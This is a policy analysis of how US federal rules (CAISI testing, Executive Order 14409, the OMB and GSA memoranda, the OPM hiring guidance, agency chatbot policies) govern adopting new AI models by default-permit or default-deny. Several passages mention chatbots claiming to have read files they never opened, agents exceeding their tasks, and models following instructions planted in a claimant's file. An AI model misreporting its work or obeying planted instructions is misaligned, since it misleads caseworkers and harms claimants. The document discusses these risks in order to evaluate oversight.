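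Two federal efforts test models before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, runs the older one under voluntary agreements with companies. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

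Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these models is a sensible way to find out the worst that someone could do after defeating a model's protections, which national security officials need to know. But the results are weak evidence about the product a caseworker uses, which runs with its safeguards on and under the office's own settings. CAISI can also run tests closer to an agency's concerns. For example, its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek covered how readily agents follow planted instructions.

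An official deciding on a new model is now less likely to see such results. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, so a benefits agency might still get a result by asking. But NIST says the agreements are meant for sharing information, improving products voluntarily and helping the government understand AI capabilities. It doesn't mention using them in agencies' decisions to adopt a model.

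The newer effort began on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under Section 3, the process works as follows:

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set a threshold.
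2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

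Participation is voluntary at every step, and Trump included a clause saying the section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. An earlier draft reportedly called for a 90-day window.

The results of this process don't bind agencies deciding whether to adopt a model. An agency may use a new model without waiting for the benchmarks, and it may use one that crosses the threshold. Where the order connects covered models to agencies, it encourages more use. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, state and local governments, and organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, which may include covered frontier models.

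In May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test models deployed to federal, state and local governments. Depending on its details, the plan could have created a default deny rule for every new model in government. The June order did not include it.

An authorizing official would also have trouble using the results voluntarily. Trump provided for sharing the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but did not mention the officials who sign ATOs. The benchmarks measure hacking ability, so whether a model falls above or below the threshold is a poor guide to how well it does office work, such as reading medical records or summarizing eligibility rules.

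#### What was known by autumn 2026

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not release it. As Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out, Trump had classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see details. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings and described it for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account:

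- The framework covers only closed models, meaning those whose developers do not let others download them, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- During the 30 days, models sit in high-security environments, a limited number of employees can use them, and the government keeps detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.
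- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

Tests are better when the model is nearly finished, because it then behaves more like the one customers will get. But testing this late leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

The pre-release process excludes open models, however capable they are. This leaves a gap, because FedRAMP may not cover a tool that an agency builds for its own staff on a downloaded model.

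The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers and who has access to it as unknowns. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently and leave the final decision to government agencies, much as FedRAMP does with cloud services. These centers depend on government sponsors rather than AI companies, which would avoid the conflict of interest that FedRAMP's assessors have. However, their sponsor would often be the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

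Some critics think the process is already mandatory in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned after the order came out that voluntary arrangements could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner points to two events. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release on July 8. Two cases in one month are strong evidence of pressure on companies, but they can't show whether the government applies a consistent rule.

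If Conner is right, the most powerful closed models face something close to default deny before release. Agencies benefit indirectly, since they can't adopt a model that its developer hasn't released. But the review covers dangers to national security and ends when the model comes out, so a benefits office can't learn from it whether the model will follow instructions hidden in a claimant's file.

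### What contracts require

Contracts are the one federal check here that directly concerns what a model tells its users. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and OMB put it into practice that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memorandum that OMB numbered M-26-04, told agencies to require vendors of large language models to comply with two principles:

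- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate answers in favor of ideological dogmas, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

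The memorandum applies to any language model an agency buys, however the agency uses it, including models inside other software. It exempts national security systems and models that agencies get free under open-source licenses, although agencies should check those models before use. New solicitations had to include the terms immediately. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract through an option.

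Before buying, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

1. an acceptable use policy
2. model, system or data cards, which are documents where developers summarize training, known risks and test scores
3. resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it. Vought's examples include the hidden instructions that steer the model's answers, bias test results, and any changes a reseller made to the developer's model. Vought also advised agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's weights.

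Nearly all of this evidence comes from the vendor, and Vought did not require agencies to test anything before buying. The truth-seeking principle is relevant to a chatbot that reports having read bank statements it never opened, but neither principle concerns planted instructions or agents that exceed their tasks. Developers often publish test results on both problems in their system cards, but an agency could meet its duties under M-26-04 without reading them.

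Vought told agencies to state explicitly that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment. This supports terminating a contract for default, meaning the vendor's failure to perform, if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Before that can happen, a user has to notice and report a bad answer, the agency has to decide that the answer breaks the terms, and the vendor has to refuse to fix the problem. The chatbot can stay in use throughout. Agencies thus apply a mild form of default deny before signing, because the vendor has to produce documents, and default permit afterward.

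Vought addressed new versions in a footnote, which says agencies should "consider" requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components. Without that requirement, an agency may have GPT-5.5's documents on file while its staff use GPT-5.6. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

GSA has since written its own contract clause for AI. It first issued the clause as a "deviation", which let agencies use it in new contracts right away, and made it mandatory on October 19, 2026 while formal rulemaking continued. For *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Will (2026) interviewed people who had commented on the drafts. Most welcomed the changes, and their main remaining worry was the part that comes from the "Woke AI" order.

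GSA removed the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of the clause. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. They must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the principles. The government also "reserves the right" to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content".

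Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "hallelujah" and said they showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, sees some room for officials to "force the hand of a vendor" but thinks the final text is better balanced than the drafts. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, said several parts could still discourage firms from selling to the government. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

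These objections matter for the choice of default because a vague standard could block almost any model if vendors had to meet it before a purchase, whereas under the clause it mostly gives officials a reason to act against a product that staff already use. The clause is therefore a form of default permit with broad grounds for removal, and its fairness depends on who uses those grounds and why. The "reasonable efforts" standard also protects vendors, since a model can give wrong answers without the vendor breaching the contract.

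The clause is clearer about data than about behavior. GSA defined "government usage context" to help determine which records of an agency's activity a vendor must protect. Tillipman had proposed asking whether information is tied to government use and whether it shows how the government operates, even if no single record does so alone. For example, a benefits office's questions to a chatbot might together reveal which claims the office treats as suspicious. Tillipman sees a tension, because tighter limits on data can make the product worse or discourage vendors.

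GSA put its AI terms into a discount agreement with OpenAI in September. The agreement gives agencies half off usage "across ChatGPT models", so a new OpenAI model presumably needs no new deal.

### The default for a new version

Suppose the benefits office already has an ATO, a certified chatbot and a signed contract, and the company releases a new model. The table shows what happens under each check if no official acts.

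| Check | What happens to the new version | Default |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP change rules, adaptive | Staff can use it, and the agency may hear up to 10 business days later | Default permit |
| FedRAMP change rules, transformative | The company can proceed after 30 business days' notice | Default permit, with time to object |
| CAISI testing | The company can release it with or without a test | Default permit |
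| Executive Order 14409 | The company may delay it for government access, and agencies can use it after release | Default permit in law, arguably default deny in practice until release |
| M-26-04 | The old documents suffice unless the contract requires new ones | Default permit |
| GSA clause | The company must make reasonable efforts at accuracy, and the government may evaluate the model | Default permit |

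Default deny therefore applies mainly when an agency first adopts a service. After that, an agency that objects to a new version has to find the problem itself, and the rules don't guarantee it any test results.

An agency can change this for its own staff. An ATO can include restrictions, so an authorizing official could approve particular model versions and require a new decision before staff use another. A contracting officer could turn Vought's footnote into a binding term and ask for the new system card before the switch. The benefits office could then run its own test on old claims, including a few with planted instructions, and compare the results with the current model's. This takes staff time for every release, and it works only if the vendor lets customers choose their model. Developers also retire old models, so an office that hadn't finished its test before the old model was retired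 would have to accept the new version untested or do without the chatbot.

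## Rules by use: what OMB allows and what it holds back

An agency with a certified chatbot, a signed ATO and a contract may still have to keep staff from using the chatbot for certain jobs. OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, April 3, 2025) governs these uses and contains both defaults. It permits ordinary uses of AI and requires agencies to remove obstacles to them. High-impact uses must meet a list of minimum safeguards, and an agency must stop any that don't.

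### Ordinary uses

OMB told agencies to "remove unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements that inhibit innovation". It also told agency heads to let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level accept the risk of an AI use.

M-25-21 does not list permitted uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) comes closest, naming 20 common uses that an agency may report collectively instead of one by one. They include writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, sorting email, transcribing meetings and generating code.

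OMB's default permission applies only to the AI use. OMB has said that accepting the risk of a use is separate from authorizing the system it runs on, so a chatbot that drafts harmless memos still needs an authorization to operate (ATO).

### High-impact uses

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a significant, material, legal or binding effect on civil rights, liberties or privacy; access to programs such as housing, credit or employment; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic assets, including classified information. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

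For these uses an agency must carry out seven practices:

1. **Testing before deployment.** An agency that can't inspect the model may question the service and study its answers, or send test data to the vendor and get the results.
2. **An impact assessment before deployment.** It covers the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. The person who accepts the risk signs it.
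3. **Ongoing monitoring** for poor performance and harm, including periodic human review where feasible.
4. **Training** for the people who operate the AI and act on its output.
5. **Human oversight**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Human review and a chance to appeal** for people whom a decision harms, when appropriate.
7. **A way for users and the public to give feedback**, where appropriate.

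The first two requirements amount to default deny because the agency must finish them before it deploys anything, but the agency approves its own work. The impact assessment needs an independent reviewer, who may be a colleague who had no part in development. The reviewer's concerns go to the official accepting the risk, who can sign anyway.

These practices partly fill the gap that FedRAMP and the contract rules leave when a company replaces a model. An agency must design its monitoring to detect changes after deployment, and must plan to reassess the AI after a significant modification, meaning one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Agencies don't have these duties for ordinary uses, so the same model replacement could require a new assessment in one office and go unexamined in another.

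OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for a decision or action in any of 15 areas:

1. safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, food safety and traffic control
2. movements of robots, vehicles or industrial equipment that could seriously injure people
3. attack or active defense that could seriously injure people
4. hazardous chemicals and biological agents
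5. design or testing of equipment and structures whose failure would endanger people
6. medical diagnosis and treatment, medical devices, and the allocation of care under public insurance
7. access to government facilities and their security
8. sanctions, export controls and other trade restrictions
9. blocking protected speech or limiting its reach
10. law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects, forecasting crime and informing parole decisions
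11. risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter or stay in the country
12. biometric identification of people in public places
13. applications for federal benefits and services, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties
14. federal hiring, pay, promotion, discipline and dismissal
15. translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision

### Ways around the safeguards

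An agency can avoid some or all of the seven practices in three ways. One is to rebut the presumption, which requires an "appropriate agency official" to conclude that a listed use doesn't meet the definition and to notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer doesn't have to approve the conclusion but can reverse it at any time. OMB receives the conclusion only on request, but the agency must publish a summary with its justification.

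Agencies can also skip a required practice under a waiver, which only the Chief AI Officer can grant. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system, that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must recertify the waiver every year. Under OMB's reporting guidance, the officer must also notify OMB of the waiver within 30 days, and agencies had to post summaries of their waivers online by April 3, 2026. If a use is too sensitive to list publicly, the agency must still publish how many practices it waived.

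The last is a pilot of limited scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer certifies it, people who interact with the AI can opt out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable.

Rebutting the presumption is the easiest of the three. A lower-ranking official can do it, it needs no yearly renewal, and it exempts the AI from all seven practices at once. It is also partly circular, because the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, and the usual rebuttal is that the AI does not serve as one.

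### What changed from 2024

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Young signed in March 2024. The older memorandum had the same structure. Young told agencies to remove barriers to AI but required minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses. According to Just Security, from December 2024 agencies had to stop using any such system that they could not bring into compliance. Brookings noted the similarity between the memoranda in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

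The default for each kind of use therefore stayed the same, but several things around it changed:

- **The deadline.** Agencies had until December 1, 2024 under the old memorandum, and Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* describes a process for requesting extensions. M-25-21 moved the date to April 3, 2026. It has no extension process, but the new date worked like a 16-month extension for everyone.
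- **The categories.** OMB merged the two into one. Its new examples leave out election integrity, FedScoop found, and the use of a person's voice or likeness without consent.
- **The presumption.** OMB had used the phrase "principal basis" in 2024 as well, but its presumption then extended to AI that would significantly influence an outcome.
- **The Chief AI Officer's job.** In 2024 this officer had to set up controls, in OMB's wording, to "ensure that their agency does not use AI that is not in compliance", including by helping other officials weigh AI risks in ATO decisions. M-25-21 still gives the officer oversight of compliance, but the White House fact sheet that MeriTalk quotes recasts the role as "change agents and AI advocates".

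The last change may matter most, because the official who grants waivers and can overturn rebuttals is now also the agency's chief promoter of AI.

M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that the memo takes precedence over OPM's own guidance where the two conflict.

### Classification decides almost everything

The safeguards apply only to AI uses labeled high-impact, and agencies give few of their uses that label. Agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, more than double the 1,757 reported the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports less growth. Much of the increase came from NASA, which included research projects it had previously left out. About 12 percent of the 2025 uses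 were high-impact, compared with roughly 16 percent in the two older categories in 2024. Agencies determined that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not.

Research projects may explain part of the drop. But Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified the 110 by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be easier to tell whether AI plays any part in it.

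The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used this reasoning for ELITE, a Palantir tool for generating leads. DHS said the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and so are not a principal basis for decisions about anyone. Varoon Mathur, a former OMB adviser on AI, told FedScoop that the classification was "jarring to see". Officers can still use the addresses to choose where to look, even though the list does not determine whom they arrest.

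The clearest evidence comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), where clinical staff had both general chatbots and a specialized AI scribe that drafts notes of medical visits. VA officials labeled the scribe high-impact, which triggered feedback loops and ways to detect patterns of error, according to TechTarget. VA GPT and Copilot Chat did not get the same safeguards because they lacked that label, although staff used them for similar notes. The department's inspector general studied the chatbots from October 2025 to February 2026 and found "risks for patient safety" and a limited ability to monitor errors, FedScoop reported. A general-purpose chatbot is easy to classify as an office tool because agencies don't buy it for a specific high-risk job.

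### The hiring memo

On August 27, 2026, OPM addressed the "principal basis" test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). Although OMB presumes that AI used in federal hiring is high-impact, OPM considers four kinds of use "generally not high-impact": drafting job announcements and related material, supporting the evaluation of applicants (including screening résumés against minimum qualifications), checking files before a final offer, and analyzing completed hiring in aggregate. In an appendix, OPM extends this view to AI that ranks or scores candidates, on stricter conditions.

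OPM argues that when an official independently reviews the record, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the justification comes from the official's judgment rather than the AI's output. OPM says the agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials merely ratify the AI's output or if nobody can trace a score back to the applicant's answers and the agency's scoring plan. The agency must also document its conclusion to the Chief AI Officer, and existing rules on veterans' preference, disability access and privacy still apply.

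Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, made the case for the memo in a blog post, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. An employee who tries something new risks being accused of misuse, while the benefits go to others in the agency, so "many people freeze". This is the problem of blame under default deny. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and Starr is right that the problem hurts applicants when they wait for an offer or take another job.

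Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the guidance is generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions, but objected that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without being high-impact under this reading. Anex-Ries gave applicant evaluation as the most striking example. An AI assessment or recommendation will probably influence who gets hired, yet the agency wouldn't have to test the tool or monitor it for harm. Both sides agree that a high-impact label does not forbid a use, as OPM states in the memo.

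The disagreement is about whether hiring officials will read the applications when they have hundreds of them and a tidy summary of each. OPM's conditions require the official to consider the entire package, including the source documents. If officials do that, the AI saves them time finding the relevant lines but not time reading. If they skip the reading, they save much more time, but the use becomes high-impact by OPM's own test, and the agency's determination that it isn't high-impact no longer holds. The agency writes that determination from a description of the workflow, often before anyone knows how officials will behave. OPM's model wording commits an agency to revisit the determination if audits show that the review isn't working, but the agency has to run the audits.

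By contrast, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) labeled its AI résumé screener high-impact. It first deployed the screener in January 2026 and had retired it by July.

### The caseworker's three requests

The OPM memo covers only hiring, but the phrase it interprets also applies to the benefits caseworker, whose chatbot now has an authorization to operate (ATO).

Summarizing the public eligibility regulations is an ordinary use. It closely resembles the "lengthy report" example on OMB's list of common uses, and the caseworker can start immediately.

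Summarizing a claimant's file is harder to classify. Decisions on federal benefits are on the presumed list, but only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. A caseworker who uses the summary to find the bank statements, then reads them and decides, has a good argument that the summary was not a principal basis. A caseworker who reads only the summary and denies the claim has made it the basis for the denial. The office would have to classify both in advance, as a single use, without knowing how many caseworkers work each way. If a senior official writes to the Chief AI Officer that caseworkers always check the file, the office can go ahead without testing the summaries.

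An agent that drafts and files denials is high-impact if it also works out who is ineligible. The office would have to test it, perhaps on old claims, and complete a signed impact assessment. It would also have to give claimants human review and a chance to appeal, which it could do through its existing appeals process. It could start sooner with a small pilot if the Chief AI Officer certified the pilot.

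The office might instead have the caseworker decide each claim and let the agent only write and file the letter. OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions, so this more clerical use could still fall under it. For example, an agent that files a denial under the wrong name would cut off the wrong person's benefits.

### The April 2026 deadline

By April 3, 2026, agencies had to document the minimum practices for every high-impact use or "safely discontinue" it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives the main results from their answers and inventories.

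| Agency | Outcome around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or ended uses that fell short; listed one high-impact use, which removes personal information from records |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
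| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every practice |
| Energy | Relabeled two Oak Ridge uses, including Microsoft Copilot tools; reported one waiver |
| General Services Administration | Ended nothing; published an inventory without risk levels |
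| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The rule did stop some uses on paper. The public record doesn't show how any of them performed in tests, so it's unclear whether agencies shut down dangerous tools or ones that weren't worth the paperwork. Agencies could also escape the requirements by relabeling a use as not high-impact. FedScoop found hardly any waivers, and the Energy Department's was for a document search tool at Los Alamos that it had already classified as not high-impact. Waivers may be rare because officials chose easier ways to avoid the requirements, or because agencies complied.

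DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages, posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier entries on safeguards. ICE moved a license plate reader, operational since September 2025, back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the practices. It also retired its "Hurricane Score", which had rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to disappear since 2019. By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool to high-impact.

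Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July with the DHS uses that had no public information on safeguards. The department may have had safeguards and not reported them. But M-25-21 relies on the officials who run a tool to stop using it when the deadline passes, whereas a default-deny control on a laptop blocks an unlisted program automatically.

The Department of Agriculture's failure was more basic. Its inspector general concluded that the department had prioritized using AI over cybersecurity and governance controls (USDA OIG, 2026). The department missed the deadlines for both its generative AI policy and the minimum practices, according to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*, and relied on its offices to report their own AI uses once a year. Of the 82 AI uses that auditors identified, 73 had no authorization to operate (ATO), ExecutiveGov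 reported. Most of the department's known AI had therefore bypassed the default-deny rule for systems before anyone considered whether its use was high-impact.

### The national security track

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence and many military systems. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices, though OMB encourages them to comply. The Defense Department must apply the practices to its systems that are not national security systems, but it doesn't have to list its AI uses individually.

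The rules for national security systems come from the president. On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 with NSPM-11, which also bars companies from altering military models without approval. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to give national security staff broad access to the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Agencies must also remove unnecessary barriers and revise their buying procedures to bring in new models from several vendors quickly.

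This is close to default permit for access to models, but agencies must still test AI for security and function, and the systems they adopt must be reliable and controllable. Trump gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, and told them to keep it consistent with rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". The order set the same 120-day deadline for faster buying procedures and for submitting standard testing methods, so an agency could be able to buy a new model quickly before it had an agreed way to test one.

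The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Trump did make commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties. But he ordered a classified annex, and intelligence agencies publish no inventory of their uses. Outsiders therefore can't check which uses an agency has held back, as they can, imperfectly, with the VA or DHS.

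## Agency rules on staff use of chatbots

M-25-21 left everyday uses of chatbots to the agencies and ordered each one to write a policy on generative AI. A caseworker who opens ChatGPT in a browser to check a public regulation, for example, isn't running a high-impact use and may not be using anything the agency has bought. Most large agencies already had some kind of rule. They had begun writing them in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and many of the early rules applied default deny to public chatbots.

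### The first wave, 2023 and 2024

The Environmental Protection Agency told its staff in early May 2023 that it was blocking ChatGPT and similar sites. Federal News Network reported that the agency called this an interim decision while it assessed legal, privacy and cybersecurity concerns.

GSA followed on June 9 with a letter from its chief information officer, David Shive, that blocked public chatbots on GSA's network and devices. Staff could get an exception for research relevant to their jobs, or for non-sensitive uses that involved only public information or general questions. They had to describe the intended use on a request form and acknowledge the rule against exposing internal data. Even with an exception, they could not enter nonpublic information, including ordinary emails and drafts. Shive was concerned that a company might train its model on what staff typed and later reveal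 it to others. The letter also prohibited government work on personal devices, except those that met GSA's own rules, which closed an obvious way around the block.

GSA employees therefore needed permission to ask a chatbot even questions that anyone could type into a search engine. Other agencies kept similar blocks for years. In summer 2025, the acting director of CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, used ChatGPT under a temporary exception to its block, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026).

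The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted a looser form of default deny in October 2023. It conditionally approved ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2 by name. FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?* reports that staff could seek approval and attend training, and could use the tools only with public information. Such a list needs constant updating, because an approval that names one version leaves staff unsure whether they may use the next. Anthropic, for example, has long since replaced Claude 2.

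The Interior Department told employees they "may not disclose non-public data" to a generative AI system "unless or until" the department authorized that system. It also applied its ban on installing unauthorized software, but using a chatbot in a browser requires no installation. The rules therefore left unclear whether an employee could use a chatbot that way to ask about a published regulation.

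FedScoop found that rules at the other agencies varied widely. The Agriculture Department rated ChatGPT's risk as "high" and barred staff from using generative AI at work, although OpenAI disputed the relevance of a vulnerability the department had cited. The Social Security Administration and the Energy Department issued temporary blocks, though Energy made exceptions based on need. The State Department did not rule out any type of software in advance and let staff use generative AI with unclassified information. The Justice Department wrote no separate rule. All of these agencies could reach the same chatbots, so their rules differed because of their data and how much risk their officials would accept. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 discouraged outright bans but let agencies choose their own limits.

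### Interior and Energy now

Interior's current rule is close to pure default permit for public tools. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, signed on February 18, 2026, permits staff to use generative AI over public networks on three conditions:

1. They do not use it with sensitive data.
2. No supplemental guidance prohibits it.
3. They follow the department's existing rules of behavior for computer users.

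Interior's examples of permitted tools include free and paid personal accounts. Staff don't have to fill in a form, check a list of approved products or get a signature. To stop the use of a tool, the department has to write guidance against it.

The limit on data is much tighter than the limit on tools. Interior's definition of sensitive information includes any personal information, procurement material, controlled unclassified information (a federal label for material that is not secret but needs protection) and "pre-decisional information". The last category covers drafts and advice that officials write before making a decision, which is much of what an office produces. Interior lists memo drafting among the ordinary uses of generative AI, but an employee drafting a memo about a proposed rule would usually have to use an approved tool.

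Employees judge for themselves whether information is sensitive, by checking a document's markings or asking someone. If an employee misjudges a draft and pastes it into a personal account, probably nobody will notice. Saltzer and Schroeder expected this kind of unnoticed error from rules that permit by default. The error is also easy to make because one product can contain both an approved tool and a public one. Interior distinguishes "work" modes, which draw on an employee's own email and files and need authorization for sensitive data, from "web" modes, which send the prompt over public networks and are not allowed to receive sensitive data.

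The Energy Department kept a default deny rule for AI tools. Its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), approved on December 29, requires security chiefs or authorizing officials to ensure that AI products comply with FISMA and FedRAMP through the authorization to operate (ATO) process. For a downloaded or home-built model that FedRAMP doesn't cover, they must approve an equally rigorous assessment. Each tool also has its own data limit, so staff may not enter proprietary or personal information into a chatbot approved only for open data. Anyone unsure whether material is classified must ask a classification officer before entering it.

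Energy is also stricter than OMB about high-impact uses. OMB lets the official who accepts a use's risk sign off on it, but Energy requires the Chief AI Officer's approval before every high-impact deployment, including when staff apply an approved tool to a new high-impact purpose. That officer also audits any waivers.

The exemptions are broad, however. The policy does not apply to AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop a particular AI application, so it may leave out much of the work at the national laboratories. It also excludes national security systems. It has no clause on employees' use of unapproved public chatbots. Because data limits depend on a tool's approval, the policy seems to bar staff from entering any data into an unapproved tool, but they have to infer this.

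The table compares these policies clause by clause. FedScoop is the source for the older DHS and Interior rules.

| Policy | Default for a public chatbot | Data staff may enter | Who approves | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA, June 2023 | Deny, with a network block | Public information and general questions | GSA's information security office, on a request form | Job-related research and non-sensitive uses |
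| DHS, October 2023 | Deny, apart from four named tools | Public information | DHS, with training | DHS treats AI built into its own systems separately |
| Interior, 2023 | Deny for nonpublic data, unclear for public data | Public information, until Interior authorizes the system | Interior, system by system | None in the quoted rule |
| Energy, December 2025 | Deny, by implication | Whatever the tool's approval allows | Security chief or authorizing official, plus the Chief AI Officer for high-impact uses | Most research, national security systems, small certified pilots |
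| Interior, February 2026 | Permit | Anything not sensitive | Nobody | Supplemental guidance may prohibit a tool |

Several other agencies' rules fall between those of Interior and Energy. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) examined 12 agencies and found that all restricted staff use in some way. GSA and DHS limited commercial tools to public information. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had kept ChatGPT off its network in 2023, barred staff from entering sensitive VA data into public tools.

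### Why Interior moved

The Interior Department's limits on what data staff may use with chatbots barely changed between 2023 and 2026, but staff now have express permission to use chatbots with public data.

Interior does not give a specific reason for opening public tools, but the documents it cites show steady pressure to use more AI. *Interior outlines strategy for increased use of AI* (Doyle, 2024) reported that the department's 2024 compliance plan urged it to "continue to remove barriers". In April 2025, M-25-21 directed every agency to do the same. In September 2025 the secretary issued an order titled "Leading Interior's Path to Artificial Intelligence Transformation", and the new policy followed five months later.

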